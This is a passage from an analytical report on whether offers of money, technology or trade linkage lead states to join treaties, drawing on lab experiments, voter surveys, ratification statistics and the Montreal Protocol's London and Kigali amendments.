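If the other four players contribute in the high-trade version without linkage, the fifth gets 22 tokens by contributing and 25 by refusing. With linkage, refusing yields only 13. In the low-trade version, linkage makes contributing the better choice by only one token, 14 to 13. But a player who contributes alone in a linked game gets 2 tokens and would have done much better by refusing. With linkage, as in the ten-state game, full participation is therefore stable, but so is a much worse outcome.

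Every group first played five rounds without linkage. It then played four more sets of five rounds, voting on linkage before each set. Under the unilateral rule, one vote was enough to impose linkage on the whole group. Under the multilateral rule, linkage needed three votes in the high-trade version and four in the low-trade version, and those who voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds.

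| Version | Groups linking after first vote | Groups linking after last vote | Contributions in linked groups after last vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high trade | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Multilateral, high trade | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Unilateral, low trade | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Multilateral, low trade | 40% | 75% | 100% |

Players tried linkage sooner under the unilateral rule, but linkage failed more often. Of the 19 groups that tried it in the high-trade version, four failed to coordinate. In the low-trade version, all 20 groups tried it and fewer than half succeeded. If only two of the five players contributed in the high-trade version, linkage cut those two players' earnings from 16 tokens to 7 and the other three players' from 21 to 15. After 15 of 18 failures, groups either tried linkage again and failed, or gave up on it.

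In the low-trade unilateral version, every group linked after the first vote. Contributions rose from 46% to 58%, but average earnings fell from 11.3 tokens to 10.8 because players had lost trade with each other. Casari and Tavoni's club also increased cooperation but lowered earnings.

The multilateral rule worked more because it committed supporters of linkage to contribute than because it put linkage to a vote. In a further version, Barrett and Dannenberg kept the majority vote but let supporters refuse to contribute afterwards, and groups did no better than under the unilateral rule. This supports the idea of a treaty that takes effect only once enough states have bound themselves to it. Still, many players voted against linkage even though, in theory, they could not lose by supporting it. Those who never played the linked game under the multilateral rule said afterwards that they expected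 others to behave much the same with or without linkage.

The experiment gives better evidence about voting rules than about linkage. Linked groups contributed far more than unlinked ones, but they had chosen linkage, so a selection effect may explain part of the gap. The experiment also had no condition in which groups could not link.

Barrett and Dannenberg also consider a gentler linkage, in which members lower tariffs among themselves without changing those on outsiders. This is closer to a members-only benefit. They expect it to give less leverage because tariffs are already low, so countries would gain much less from further cuts than they would lose from an increase. A new benefit such as shared research could be larger, but the low-trade results suggest that coordination is fragile when the benefit only just exceeds the gain from free riding.

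### When the benefit is technology

Bosetti, Heugues and Tavoni, in *Luring others into climate action* (2017), come closest to a direct test of shared research. They put 434 students at Bocconi University in Milan into groups of seven. Each player divided 50 units between a dirty project and a clean one. Each unit in the dirty project paid the player 10 but cost everyone in the group 1, while each unit in the clean project paid 6. If the group put more than 105 of its 350 units into the dirty project, every player had a 50% chance of losing all their earnings.

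Before investing, players could join a coalition that limited each member's dirty investment. The limit fell from 15 units per member if all seven players joined to 5 if only two did. In some versions, each member raised the return on the clean project by 2% or 7%, to represent innovation. This benefit went either to members alone or to all players.

With the 7% benefit, each player gets about 358 units if everyone joins. A player who leaves can put 27 units into the dirty project without taking the group over the limit. That player gets 303 units if members keep the innovation to themselves and 361 if everyone can use it, so leaving is better only in the second case. With the 2% benefit, each player gets 284 units if everyone joins, so a player gains by leaving even if outsiders get none of the innovation.

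| Version | Average members, out of seven | Groups exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition possible | – | 89% |
| Coalition without innovation | 1.7 | 83% |
| 2% benefit, members only | 2.5 | 81% |
| 2% benefit, open to all | 1.8 | 68% |
| 7% benefit, members only | 4.3 | 56% |
| 7% benefit, open to all | 2.5 | 59% |

A large members-only benefit attracted members, though fewer than the seven theory predicted. Opening the benefit to everyone cut average membership from 4.3 to 2.5 but hardly changed how often groups exceeded the limit, because outsiders then also earned more from the clean project and invested less in the dirty one. Total dirty investment was still lower when only members received the benefit, at 117 units compared with 139. When the benefit was small, sharing it with everyone was clearly safer, although fewer players joined.

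The best policy for membership may therefore differ from the best policy for safety, depending on what the technology does. In the experiment, innovation made the safe choice more profitable, so its spread reduced the danger. Sharing a dual-use technology with outsiders could have the opposite effect. The players also did no actual research, and members could not cheat, because the rules fixed their investments. So although the experiment shows that people respond to a technological advantage reserved for members, it didn't test whether states would trust each other to supply one.

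### What voters will accept

A government that offers technology or money may also need support at home. Researchers often study this support with conjoint experiments, in which people choose between pairs of hypothetical agreements whose terms vary at random. In *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, Nair and Peyton (2022) asked 1,751 American adults in April 2021 to compare agreements on distributing COVID-19 vaccines.

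Raising the cost per household from $1 to $20 made respondents 18 percentage points less likely to choose an agreement, and raising it from $1 to $5 made them 7 points less likely. Increasing the number of participating countries from 20 to 170 made them 11 points more likely to choose one, as did distributing vaccines according to the number of people at risk instead of countries' ability to pay. Respondents were also about 7 points more likely to choose an agreement if poor countries paid something than if rich countries paid everything. Compulsory sharing of vaccine technology made little difference.

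This suggests American voters would let their government share technology if the cost to them stayed low. Raising enough money would be harder, since a payment of $20 per household would raise about $2.4 billion, compared with the roughly $50 billion needed to vaccinate 70% of the world's population. In a second survey, of 4,214 Americans later that year, Nair and Peyton found more support for sending vaccines made in the United States and for buying out patents. Both policies can bring money to American companies, which may be part of their appeal.

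Climate surveys also find that voters in donor countries care about the terms of a deal. *Obtaining public support for North-South climate funding* reports more support when countries share the burden evenly, make decisions jointly and spend the money on cutting emissions. Funds that only compensate poorer countries, without contributing to a global public good, were unlikely to win support. The study surveyed 1,500 people in each of two countries, the United States and Germany, according to Good Authority's *What type of climate change funding for developing countries*. *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* found that lower costs, fair cost-sharing, wider membership and a small sanction all made agreements more popular in France, Germany, Britain and the United States.

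Andonova, Zucca and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in Switzerland for *International climate adaptation assistance*. The amount of aid made no difference to respondents' support for it, but they favoured recipient countries that traded with Switzerland and voted with it in the UN Security Council. Countries holding out against a treaty may do neither, so voters may not want to help the countries that the treaty most needs to win over.

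Less evidence comes from recipient countries. Researchers asked 2,006 Americans in 2022 and 1,459 Indians in 2022 and 2023 matching questions about climate funding. The Indian respondents, who were richer and better educated than the average citizen, disliked grants that went only to companies from the donor country. Splitting the grants between donor and Indian companies removed this objection, and Americans liked a similar split about as much as giving all the money to American companies. In both countries, support rose by roughly ten points when 15% of the money went to people harmed by climate change or climate policy. Indians were also more supportive when more developing countries had accepted similar funding.

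This suggests that recipients of technology transfer will care who controls the work as well as how much they receive. But the Indian respondents judged offers of money tied to conditions on gender equality, minority rights or trade. None of these conditions required India to limit its emissions, so the responses can't show whether funding would make voters more willing to accept a treaty's main obligation.

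### From students and voters to governments

*Attitudes toward global policies* (2023) found little sign of insincere support for a costly global climate scheme among 8,000 people in the United States and four European countries. Respondents showed no tendency to exaggerate their support in a list experiment, which lets them conceal their individual answers, and majorities were willing to sign a real petition. But such policies rarely come up in political debate, so public approval does not necessarily lead a government to make an offer.

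In experiments where one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing, experienced policymakers rejected low offers more often than students did and tended to offer more. A government may therefore reject terms that seem unfair even if accepting them would leave it better off, and experiments with students may understate how generous an offer needs to be.

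Negotiators also took part in an experiment at the 2015 Paris climate conference, reported in *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*. The researchers repeated its main parts with 113 business students playing national delegates. The students knew the subject unusually well but were less influenced by national agendas than real negotiators were. The experiment was about how people use climate forecasts, and neither it nor the bargaining experiments offered officials a benefit for joining a treaty. *Climate negotiations* (2018) surveyed diplomats at the 2013 Warsaw conference about the causes of slow progress, but a survey of opinions cannot show how they would respond to a different offer.

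The experiments may differ from real treaties even more in enforcement than in the kind of player. Barrett and Dannenberg's most successful groups played under a rule that made supporters of linkage contribute for five rounds. Governments that ratify a treaty are also legally bound, but no one can make them comply as reliably, and many treaties let them withdraw with a year's notice.

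## Statistical comparisons of many treaties

Since 1950, governments have decided whether to ratify hundreds of environmental treaties, only some of which offered members help. Researchers can look for patterns in those decisions, which carried real costs and obligations, unlike the choices students make in laboratory experiments. But negotiators did not choose at random which treaties would offer help.

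### A record of every chance to ratify

Most of these studies start from a table with one row for each treaty, country and year. Suppose a treaty opened for ratification in 1990 and a country ratified it in 1993. The country gets a 0 for 1990, 1991 and 1992, and a 1 for 1993. It has no rows for that treaty after 1993, since otherwise it would seem to ratify again every year. A country that still hadn't ratified by the end of 2000 would have eleven 0s.

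Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, built a table like this for 160 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. It has 538,036 rows, and fewer than 1% of them record a ratification. Their model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the chance that a country ratifies a treaty in a given year, a is a constant, each x is a feature of the treaty or the country, and each b measures how strongly that feature goes with ratification. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of ratifying. If b is 0.55 for treaties that offer assistance, those treaties have e^0.55, or 1.73, times the odds of otherwise similar treaties that offer none. "Otherwise similar" covers only the features in the model, which include the country's wealth, its level of democracy and the number of other countries that have already ratified.

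Whether a treaty offers assistance varies only from treaty to treaty, so the half a million rows of data provide only 220 cases to compare. Spilker and Koubi report that their results hold when they allow for this.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) used a simpler design in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* Their dataset had one row for each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006 and adjusted for how long each had been open.

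### The estimated effect of assistance

Bernauer and colleagues recorded whether each treaty's text included a promise of technical or financial help in meeting the treaty's goals, and separated help for all members from help for developing countries only. Spilker and Koubi drew on the same coding, so the two studies are not independent.

| Feature of the treaty | Ratifications by 2006 (Bernauer and colleagues) | Odds of ratifying in a given year (Spilker and Koubi) |
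|---|---|---|
| Assistance for all members | +79% | +35% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +73% |
| Concerns a global public good | −45% | −42% |

In both studies, states ratified treaties that provide assistance more often, especially when the assistance was for developing countries. Treaties on global public goods attracted fewer members than treaties on domestic matters such as local wildlife, as free-riding theory predicts. In Spilker and Koubi's model, assistance for developing countries offsets this disadvantage almost exactly.

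They also estimate that, with the other variables at their averages, assistance for developing countries adds 0.3 percentage points to a country's chance of ratifying in a given year. Combined with the 73% rise in the odds, this implies a chance of about 0.4% a year without assistance and 0.7% with it. If those chances stayed the same for 20 years, about 8 countries in 100 would ratify without assistance and 13 with it.

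The difference between 8 and 13 is more informative than either number. Actual ratification rates are much higher, partly because countries drop out of the data once they ratify, so most of the rows describe the slowest ones. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of this research by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, reports that high-income countries ratified about 57% of the treaties open to them, developing countries 43%, and the least developed countries 36%. It also warns that many studies treat every country as a possible member of every treaty, which makes the estimated chances of ratification too low when the sample includes regional agreements.

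Imitation may explain part of the gap between the 648% and 73% increases. In Spilker and Koubi's model, each country that has already ratified raises the odds that others will ratify by about 2%, so 20 extra ratifiers would raise them by roughly half. Their estimate for assistance holds the number of earlier ratifiers constant, so it excludes this effect. The count used by Bernauer and colleagues includes it, along with anything else that made the treaties with assistance popular.

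### Funds and who pays into them

A treaty fund can put states off as well as attract them, because members may have to pay into it. Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer (2020), in *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, studied 154 countries and 178 treaties from 1950 to 2011. They found that states more often ratified treaties that let non-governmental organisations attend members' meetings. They also used the same countries and treaties to study funds, counting a fund only if the treaty definitely set one up, not if it said that members "may establish" one.

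States were more likely to join agreements that had a fund, and also more likely to join if contributions were voluntary and if only some members could receive money. Voluntary contributions let a state join without having to pay. Limiting who can claim probably helps because each eligible state can expect a larger share, while donors face fewer claims. The researchers recommend voluntary contributions and limited eligibility to negotiators who want as many members as possible.

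Funds with voluntary contributions may be better at attracting members than at raising money, since donors can give little or nothing. The pattern is also only an average, with exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol, which has 197 members and a fund to which its richer members must contribute.

### Demanding terms and wide membership

Many political scientists expect a trade-off between how much a treaty requires of its members and how many states join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this case in 1996, citing the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement on marine pollution. Its negotiators won everyone's consent by removing any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased. If the trade-off is real, benefit sharing might make up for demanding terms.

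Bernauer and colleagues found only part of the expected pattern. Treaties with precise numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications than those without, but monitoring and enforcement provisions made no clear difference. Treaties with a procedure for settling disputes had 29% more ratifications, perhaps because this makes it easier to clear up vague rules and false accusations. The increase was clearest for treaties that sent disputes to an outside body such as the International Court of Justice.

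Even the result for precise targets is fragile, since the effect was small and statistically insignificant in an earlier draft, *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*. Spilker and Koubi called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and dispute settlement. Hard treaties had 24% lower odds of ratification each year. Dispute settlement therefore counts towards the hardness that deters states in Spilker and Koubi's study, although the other study found that it attracts members and used much the same coding.

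None of these features measures how much a government has to give up, which is a bigger difficulty. A vague duty may require more of a country than a precise target it already meets. Bernauer and colleagues concede that the monitoring and enforcement clauses in their sample may be too weak to deter anyone. Leinaweaver (2012), one of the studies in the survey by Bellelli and colleagues, looked at 55 agreements and found that those with precise targets tended to have more ratifications, possibly because the targets made the commitment more credible. Bellelli and colleagues conclude that stricter agreements encourage free riding, but they call the results on treaty design patchy and say it is often unclear whether a treaty requires more than its members would have done anyway.

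*Differentiation in Environmental Treaty Making* (Farias and Roger, 2023) offers a way to reconcile some of these results. It found that only 6% of environmental agreements treat developing countries as a separate group with its own terms. Greater depth went with higher participation in agreements that had such terms and with lower participation in those that did not. Gilligan (2004) had already shown in a formal model that the trade-off between depth and participation appears only when every member must adopt the same level of policy.

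A treaty can get around the trade-off by asking a lot of some members and little of others. That may be enough if the danger comes mainly from rich countries, but not if the exempt countries could cause the harm themselves. In *Regime design and cooperation*, Castro (2013) warns that countries with lighter duties have a reason to lobby to keep them in later negotiations, which can make it harder to bring everyone under stricter rules. Castro also separates three kinds of special treatment: lighter duties, more time to meet them, and help with money, skills or technology. Only the last is benefit sharing. Lighter duties alone could produce Farias and Roger's result, so it is weak evidence for technology transfer.

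Minimum-participation rules may also help, as they did in some of the models and experiments. Leinaweaver found more ratifications for agreements that entered into force only after enough states had joined. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) argues that such rules help ratification when states are unsure whether others will cooperate. These rules cost no money and transfer no technology, so studies that leave them out could mistake their effect on membership for an effect of assistance.

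### Trade restrictions and later members

*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015 and counts the countries that joined each one after it entered into force. States that join late are useful to study because most had no part in writing the terms.

Each additional provision that restricted trade was associated with about 15% more late members. Provisions that encouraged trade had no such association. The paper's suggested explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to care more about a loss than an equal gain. On that view, governments outside a treaty respond more to the threat of losing trade than to the offer of more. For example, members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna from ships registered in non-member countries, and the shipowners pressed their governments to join. Belize,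 Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone reformed their fishing practices and became members.

If this explanation is right, it counts against benefit sharing, which offers outsiders a gain. But the measures of trade provisions are too broad to support that conclusion. The restrictive provisions include limits on extracting natural resources, which 618 of the 647 agreements contain, while only 23 agreements regulate imports from non-members and 32 regulate exports to them. Many of the trade-encouraging provisions are general statements of principle that offer members no specific benefit. The link between restrictions and late members also weakened considerably when the analysis controlled for the number of initial signatories.

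In the same paper, agreements with a funding mechanism had about 2.5 times as many late members as those without, and agreements with technical assistance had about 1.8 times as many. Agreements with special terms for developing countries had roughly twice as many, though the evidence for this is weaker. There was also weak evidence that agreements with funding had fewer amendments. Most amendments in a sample the researchers checked made the rules stronger, so funding may do more to attract members than to strengthen an agreement's rules.

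### Money, training and technology

These studies provide little evidence about shared research in particular. Bernauer and colleagues cite Barrett's argument that excluding non-members from a treaty's research gives states a reason to ratify, but they can't test it with their measure of assistance, because a treaty gets the same score whether it funds training courses or provides factory designs. Spilker and Koubi's measure has the same limitation.

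The research on funds is better because it separates the effect of a fund from that of general promises of assistance. The trade study also records funding, technical assistance and special terms separately, but it estimates the effect of each without controlling for the other two. If most treaties with technical assistance also have a fund, the estimate for technical assistance will include some of the fund's effect. None of these studies separates benefits reserved for members from benefits that outsiders can also use, although the models and the experiment by Bosetti and colleagues suggest that the distinction matters a great deal for membership.

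### From environmental treaties to catastrophes

Few of the treaties in these samples concern catastrophic risks. Of the 647 agreements in the trade study, 140 deal with pollution, 108 with fisheries and only 5 with weapons. Several studies control for a treaty's subject. This removes average differences in popularity between, say, nuclear and wildlife treaties, but it does not show whether assistance works equally well for both.

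The measure of global public goods comes closest to the features of a catastrophic-risk agreement. Bernauer and colleagues, and Spilker and Koubi, both estimate one effect for assistance across all their treaties and another for global public goods. Their main models don't test whether assistance attracts fewer states when the temptation to free ride is strong, or when states fear the danger enough to join without help.

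Spilker and Koubi think their results also apply to human rights treaties, but less well to treaties whose members can punish a violation by responding in kind. A government that rearms because its rival has rearmed may deter the rival, whereas one that pollutes more because its neighbour does mostly adds to the damage. Members of an arms treaty may therefore have less need for the monitoring and enforcement clauses that seem to discourage states from joining environmental treaties.

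These estimates also give every country equal weight, whereas a catastrophic-risk agreement may depend on a few states. Bernauer and colleagues partly address this by repeating their analysis for groups of countries split by population, income and type of government, and their main findings hold in these groups. But a result for large countries in general is weak evidence of whether a particular holdout would accept an offer.

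### Whether assistance brought the members in

Selection effects could make these estimates too high if negotiators promised assistance mostly in popular treaties, or too low if they promised it mostly where poor countries were refusing to join. Castro adds that some countries may demand special terms before they will join. The terms would then affect participation, but a comparison of finished treaties leaves out the bargaining that produced them.

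The 648% estimate almost certainly includes a large selection effect. The model used by Bernauer and colleagues predicts 118 ratifications for the 1992 UN climate convention. If assistance caused the entire 648% increase, the convention would have attracted only about 16 ratifications without it (118 ÷ 7.48). But more than 20 rich countries agreed to provide the assistance, with no prospect of receiving any themselves.

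The choice of treaties may partly explain this implausible number. The sample is supposed to contain agreements that any country can join, but it includes the European Convention for the Protection of Animals during International Transport, which few countries outside Europe had much reason to ratify. Comparing treaties like that with the large UN conventions will make some of the UN conventions' wider appeal look like an effect of assistance. Farias and Roger likewise found that special terms for developing countries appear mostly in larger and more recent agreements.

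Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that if negotiators simply wrote treaties that suited everyone, ratification would not vary as much as it does. This rules out only an extreme version of the objection, since some treaties could still be more popular than others for reasons unrelated to assistance. Their comparison of country groups is more persuasive. The link between assistance and ratification was stronger among the poorest 10% and 25% of countries, which are the most likely to receive help. But a treaty on a problem that mainly affects poor countries, such as desertification, might offer assistance and also attract poor countries that would have joined without it.

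A standard remedy would be to find a factor that led negotiators to include assistance but did not otherwise affect ratification. Bernauer and colleagues say they would need one such factor for each of eight treaty features, which they consider impossible, and they accept that they can't fully remove the bias.

Spilker and Koubi's model partly addresses this problem by including the number of countries that have already ratified. That number partly reflects a treaty's general appeal, so including it makes the comparison fairer and their estimates more believable than the 648% figure. Controlling for it also hides some of any real effect, because countries that join for the assistance encourage others to follow. The model still can't account for whatever made a treaty attractive before anyone had ratified it. The research on funds controls for a treaty's subject and its other promises of help,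 while the trade study controls for its subject, its length and the wealth of its original members. Neither can control for features that nobody recorded.

The result for non-governmental organisations is another reason for caution. Letting campaigners and business groups attend meetings requires little of governments and brings them no money, yet it was also associated with more ratification. The researchers believe that such groups supply expertise and win public support, which is plausible. But popular modern treaties may also tend to combine observers, funds and training, in which case each feature would seem to attract members when studied alone.

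Several analyses show an effect in the same direction, and it is strongest among poor countries, so assistance probably brings in some states that would otherwise have stayed out or joined later. The size of the effect is much less certain. Bernauer and colleagues treated each treaty's features as fixed, so their total for the Montreal Protocol includes states that ratified before an amendment created its fund. A better test would follow one treaty whose terms changed after some states had decided whether to join.

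## Ozone and the law of the sea, two treaties that changed their terms

Two treaties come close to that test. In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, promised money and technology to developing countries after China and India had stayed out for almost three years. In 1994, governments removed a requirement to transfer mining technology from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which most industrial states had refused to ratify. The same states faced the old terms and then the new ones, so lasting differences between countries can't explain why they changed their minds. But in each treaty, other terms changed on the same day, and prices, science and politics were changing too.

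### The ozone treaty of 1987

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam, destroy ozone, as do the halons used in fire extinguishers. In Montreal in September 1987, governments agreed to hold their use of both at 1986 levels and then halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s.

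The original Montreal Protocol already favoured developing countries. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints the original wording beside the later changes. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year could delay its cuts by ten years. Members also undertook to "facilitate" its access to safer technology and to aid, but no member had to pay a set amount.

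The treaty penalized states that stayed out. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from them within a year of the treaty's start in January 1989, and planned to extend the ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

More than 20 developing countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and Nigeria, joined on these terms before the fund existed. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), which covers the London meeting that created the fund, lists them all as members. Some of them may have expected a fund when they joined, since members had begun discussing the idea in 1989.

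China and India stayed out. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, counts twelve CFC factories in China and four in India by 1989. The two countries used only a small fraction of the world's ozone-destroying chemicals, but they had more than a third of its people, and their demand was growing fast. Under the treaty's ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person, China's 1.1 billion people could have used 330,000 tonnes a year. *The road ahead*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, puts the world's total use in 1986 at about 1.16 million tonnes, so China alone could have used more than a quarter of that amount.

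China and India both objected that rich countries had caused the damage. When the treaty was signed, developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but used 88% of its CFCs. China proposed an international fund, paid for entirely by industrial countries, that would also supply substitutes, which cost more than CFCs, free of charge. India wanted an outright transfer of technology because it feared having to buy chemicals that it could not make.

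Both positions were compatible with concern about the danger. A Chinese environmental official quoted by Pfluger described the free-riding problem from the models. He acknowledged that China, with a fifth of the world's people, would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said modernisation was so attractive that China would go on producing the chemicals anyway.

### What the London meeting offered

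Members met in London in June 1990 and rewrote the bargain. The main changes, and the one important term they left alone, were these:

| Term | 1987 | After London |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in CFCs | 50% by the end of the 1990s | 100% by 2000 |
| Delay for developing countries | Ten years | Ten years |
| Money | A promise to facilitate aid | A fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" |
| Technology | A promise to facilitate access | "Every practicable step" to transfer it on fair and most favourable terms |
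| Exports of the chemicals to non-members | Banned from 1993 for developing members | Banned from 1993 for all members |

Incremental costs are the extra costs of complying with the ozone treaty. If a refrigerator factory spends $5 million on new equipment but saves $1 million by using less material, its incremental cost is $4 million, and the new Multilateral Fund could pay that amount. Richer members had to contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. A committee of seven donor and seven developing countries ran the Fund, so recipients had more control than they usually have over aid.

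Developing countries also won some protection in case the help did not arrive. Under the new text, their capacity to comply depended on the money and technology they received. A country that found the help inadequate could notify the other members, who would then suspend the procedure for dealing with violations until they had considered its case.

The United States had resisted the fund until shortly before the meeting. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was among those who urged President Bush to change position, and the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the change removed the biggest obstacle. A major contributor still insisted that the fund should set no precedent for other problems, and the final text includes a clause saying so.

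Donors made part of the money depend on more countries joining. Thatcher told the meeting that Britain would give at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major users of the chemicals joined. The Fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993. It could grow to $240 million (*53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000*, Los Angeles Times, 1990), with $40 million of the increase meant for China and $40 million for India.

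At the end of the meeting, India's delegate said the old text had discriminated against developing countries and the new one met many of their concerns. She said she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate said he would recommend ratification.

China formally joined the protocol on 14 June 1991. A week later, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991), members raised the Fund to $200 million. Ozone Secretariat records show that India joined the protocol and accepted the London changes on 19 June 1992, and its share then raised the Fund to $240 million.

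These sums were small for such large countries. China's $40 million over three years came to little more than one cent per person a year. When China joined, donors had paid in only $12.7 million for all recipients. The open-ended promise to meet extra costs must have mattered much more than the money already paid in, so China was relying on the donors to keep paying.

Seventeen countries joined in the year after the London meeting, 13 of them developing countries. About 60 had joined in the 33 months before it, or roughly 22 a year, so joining did not speed up overall. But the most willing states had presumably joined first, and the pace might have dropped further without the Fund. The two holdouts that the new terms were written to attract provide stronger evidence.

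### Money, trade and cheap substitutes

The London amendment replaced Montreal's 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out, yet China and India, which had refused to join the original treaty, accepted the stricter version. Of the terms in the table, the money and the technology are the obvious possible reasons they changed their position, and the Chinese delegation cited financial support when it announced China's accession in 1991.

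The ten-year delay was already on offer in 1987, so it can't explain the change by itself, though it may still have been necessary. A country that expected to pay for conversion in 2005 with the Fund's help faced a very different decision from one that had to start at once.

Trade limits are harder to rule out. Barrett gives them most of the credit for the treaty's success, and they were tightening as the two countries were deciding. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members in 1990, and were due to list the banned products by 1992 and stop exporting the chemicals to non-members in January 1993. India joined six months before the export ban. Each new member also raised the cost of exclusion for those still outside. By June 1990, members accounted for more than 90% of the world's production and use of the chemicals.

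The timing helps somewhat to separate the two causes. Both governments knew about the import bans in 1987 and still refused to join. But a penalty that is years away may not worry a government much, and the London meeting also strengthened the trade limits, so the threat grew at the same time as the offer.

China's refrigerator makers exported a good deal and needed to stay acceptable to foreign buyers, while its foam makers sold mostly at home. Drawing on research by Zhao and Ortolano, Pfluger reports that grants gave the domestic firms a reason to switch that they didn't get from foreign markets. This evidence concerns what firms did after China had joined, but it suggests that trade limits alone would not have persuaded a large part of Chinese industry to switch.

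The effects of payments and trade sanctions are harder to separate in India's case. Two-thirds of the users of these chemicals were small or informal businesses, and the government was not sure how to find them. The environment ministry regarded a phase-out as costly and unpopular, and Indian scientists preferred to work on local pollution, while their Chinese counterparts had pressed their government to act. Pfluger concludes that India joined because this was the best way to get the payments and avoid sanctions, and he judges that payments were the dominant factor in both countries. He relies on earlier histories of the talks, so his judgement is only as reliable as their evidence of what officials thought.

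South Korea is a counterexample. It had not yet joined the treaty at the time of the 1991 meeting, but its delegation said the country had already passed laws to control the chemicals, despite the risk of unemployment. It hoped to receive technology and money later, but had not waited for them. Under the treaty, a non-member that fully complied with the controls could be exempted from the trade limits, which gave an exporting country a strong reason to act without being paid.

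Cheap substitutes improved gradually throughout these years, which helps to explain why donors could make the offer at all. In 1989 members set up panels of outside experts, including one on technology, now the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which reports on what can replace each chemical, how soon and at what price. With that information, donors could limit how much they would have to pay. The London preamble describes the sum needed as "predictable". Gradual improvement doesn't explain, though, why two governments changed course at the same meeting.

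The offer of money probably led China to join the Montreal Protocol at least a year or two sooner, and without it China would perhaps not have joined at all. Money and trade limits together seem to have persuaded India, and nobody can say whether either alone would have been enough.

### The dispute over technology

According to an opinion article in The Hindu, India's demand for a binding duty failed after China softened its position, and India then came under pressure as the remaining holdout. By the same account, industrial countries regarded the demand as "environmental blackmail", in the words of the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick.

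Chris Patten, the British minister who had chaired the London meeting, told Parliament a few days later that governments could not guarantee the transfer of technology "because they do not own the technology" (Hansard, 1990). They could use aid to pay for licences, training and patents, and they could talk to their chemical companies. One developing country had complained in London that rich governments were passing laws to stop the export of harmful technology while claiming they could not secure the transfer of safe technology. The complaint had some force, but forbidding a company to sell something is legally and politically easier than forcing it to sell at a price the buyer can afford.

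The argument was fiercest over HFC-134a, a refrigerant that replaced one of the main CFCs. According to Down To Earth's *A case of myopia?*, three Western companies, DuPont, ICI and Elf Atochem, controlled its production. Two Indian producers, SRF and Navin Fluorine, responded by helping to pay for research at a national laboratory in Hyderabad so that they could make it themselves. Down To Earth's *The gas game* says the patent holders asked prohibitive prices for the technology and the Fund would not pay for royalties and patents. But the list of eligible costs that members approved in 1992 includes patents and extra royalties, so the Fund presumably rejected particular requests or prices and had no general rule against paying.

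Many developing countries turned instead to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which were cheaper and damaged the ozone layer less. They later had to phase out HCFCs too. If the magazine is right, the failure to share the best substitute forced factories to convert twice.

The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, a Washington environmental group, takes the opposite view. Its *Cooling India with Less Warming* (2014) argues that patents have not stopped developing countries from expanding production in the past. Rich countries switch first under the treaty, so the patents have often expired by the time developing countries have to follow. Companies can also buy licences or form joint ventures, and the Japanese manufacturer Daikin has licensed some of its patents on another refrigerant, HFC-32, for free.

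These accounts partly describe different technologies. A ten-year delay lets a country use older processes as their patents expire, but it doesn't help a producer compete in the newest chemicals while they are most profitable. The treaty seems to have done well at paying for conversion but much less well at giving recipients ownership of advanced technology, which India had asked for.

India also received less money than it had hoped for. By the mid-1990s, it had received just over $10 million of an expected $2 billion, according to Down To Earth's *The phase continues*. By the end of 2025, the Fund had approved about $345 million for India, roughly a sixth of the expected amount. This included $82 million to close down CFC production, which *A case of myopia?* called a windfall for the producers. The $2 billion may have been a realistic estimate or partly an opening bid, but either way India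 stayed in the treaty and kept cutting ozone-depleting substances. This suggests that trade limits, habit or the falling price of substitutes helped keep India complying after it joined.

In this case, membership reduced the danger. The world has phased out about 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Rich countries made most of the early cuts, but the total could not be that high unless China, India and other recipients had also made theirs.

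### The Kigali Amendment and a smaller fund

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the older chemicals, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. India at first refused to discuss controlling them under the ozone treaty. It argued that the alternatives were either patented and expensive or not yet fully tested for safety, according to Sethi's *Refrigerant gases, climate change and India*. India dropped its opposition after its prime minister, Narendra Modi, reached an understanding with President Obama, which suggests that high-level diplomacy also had an effect.

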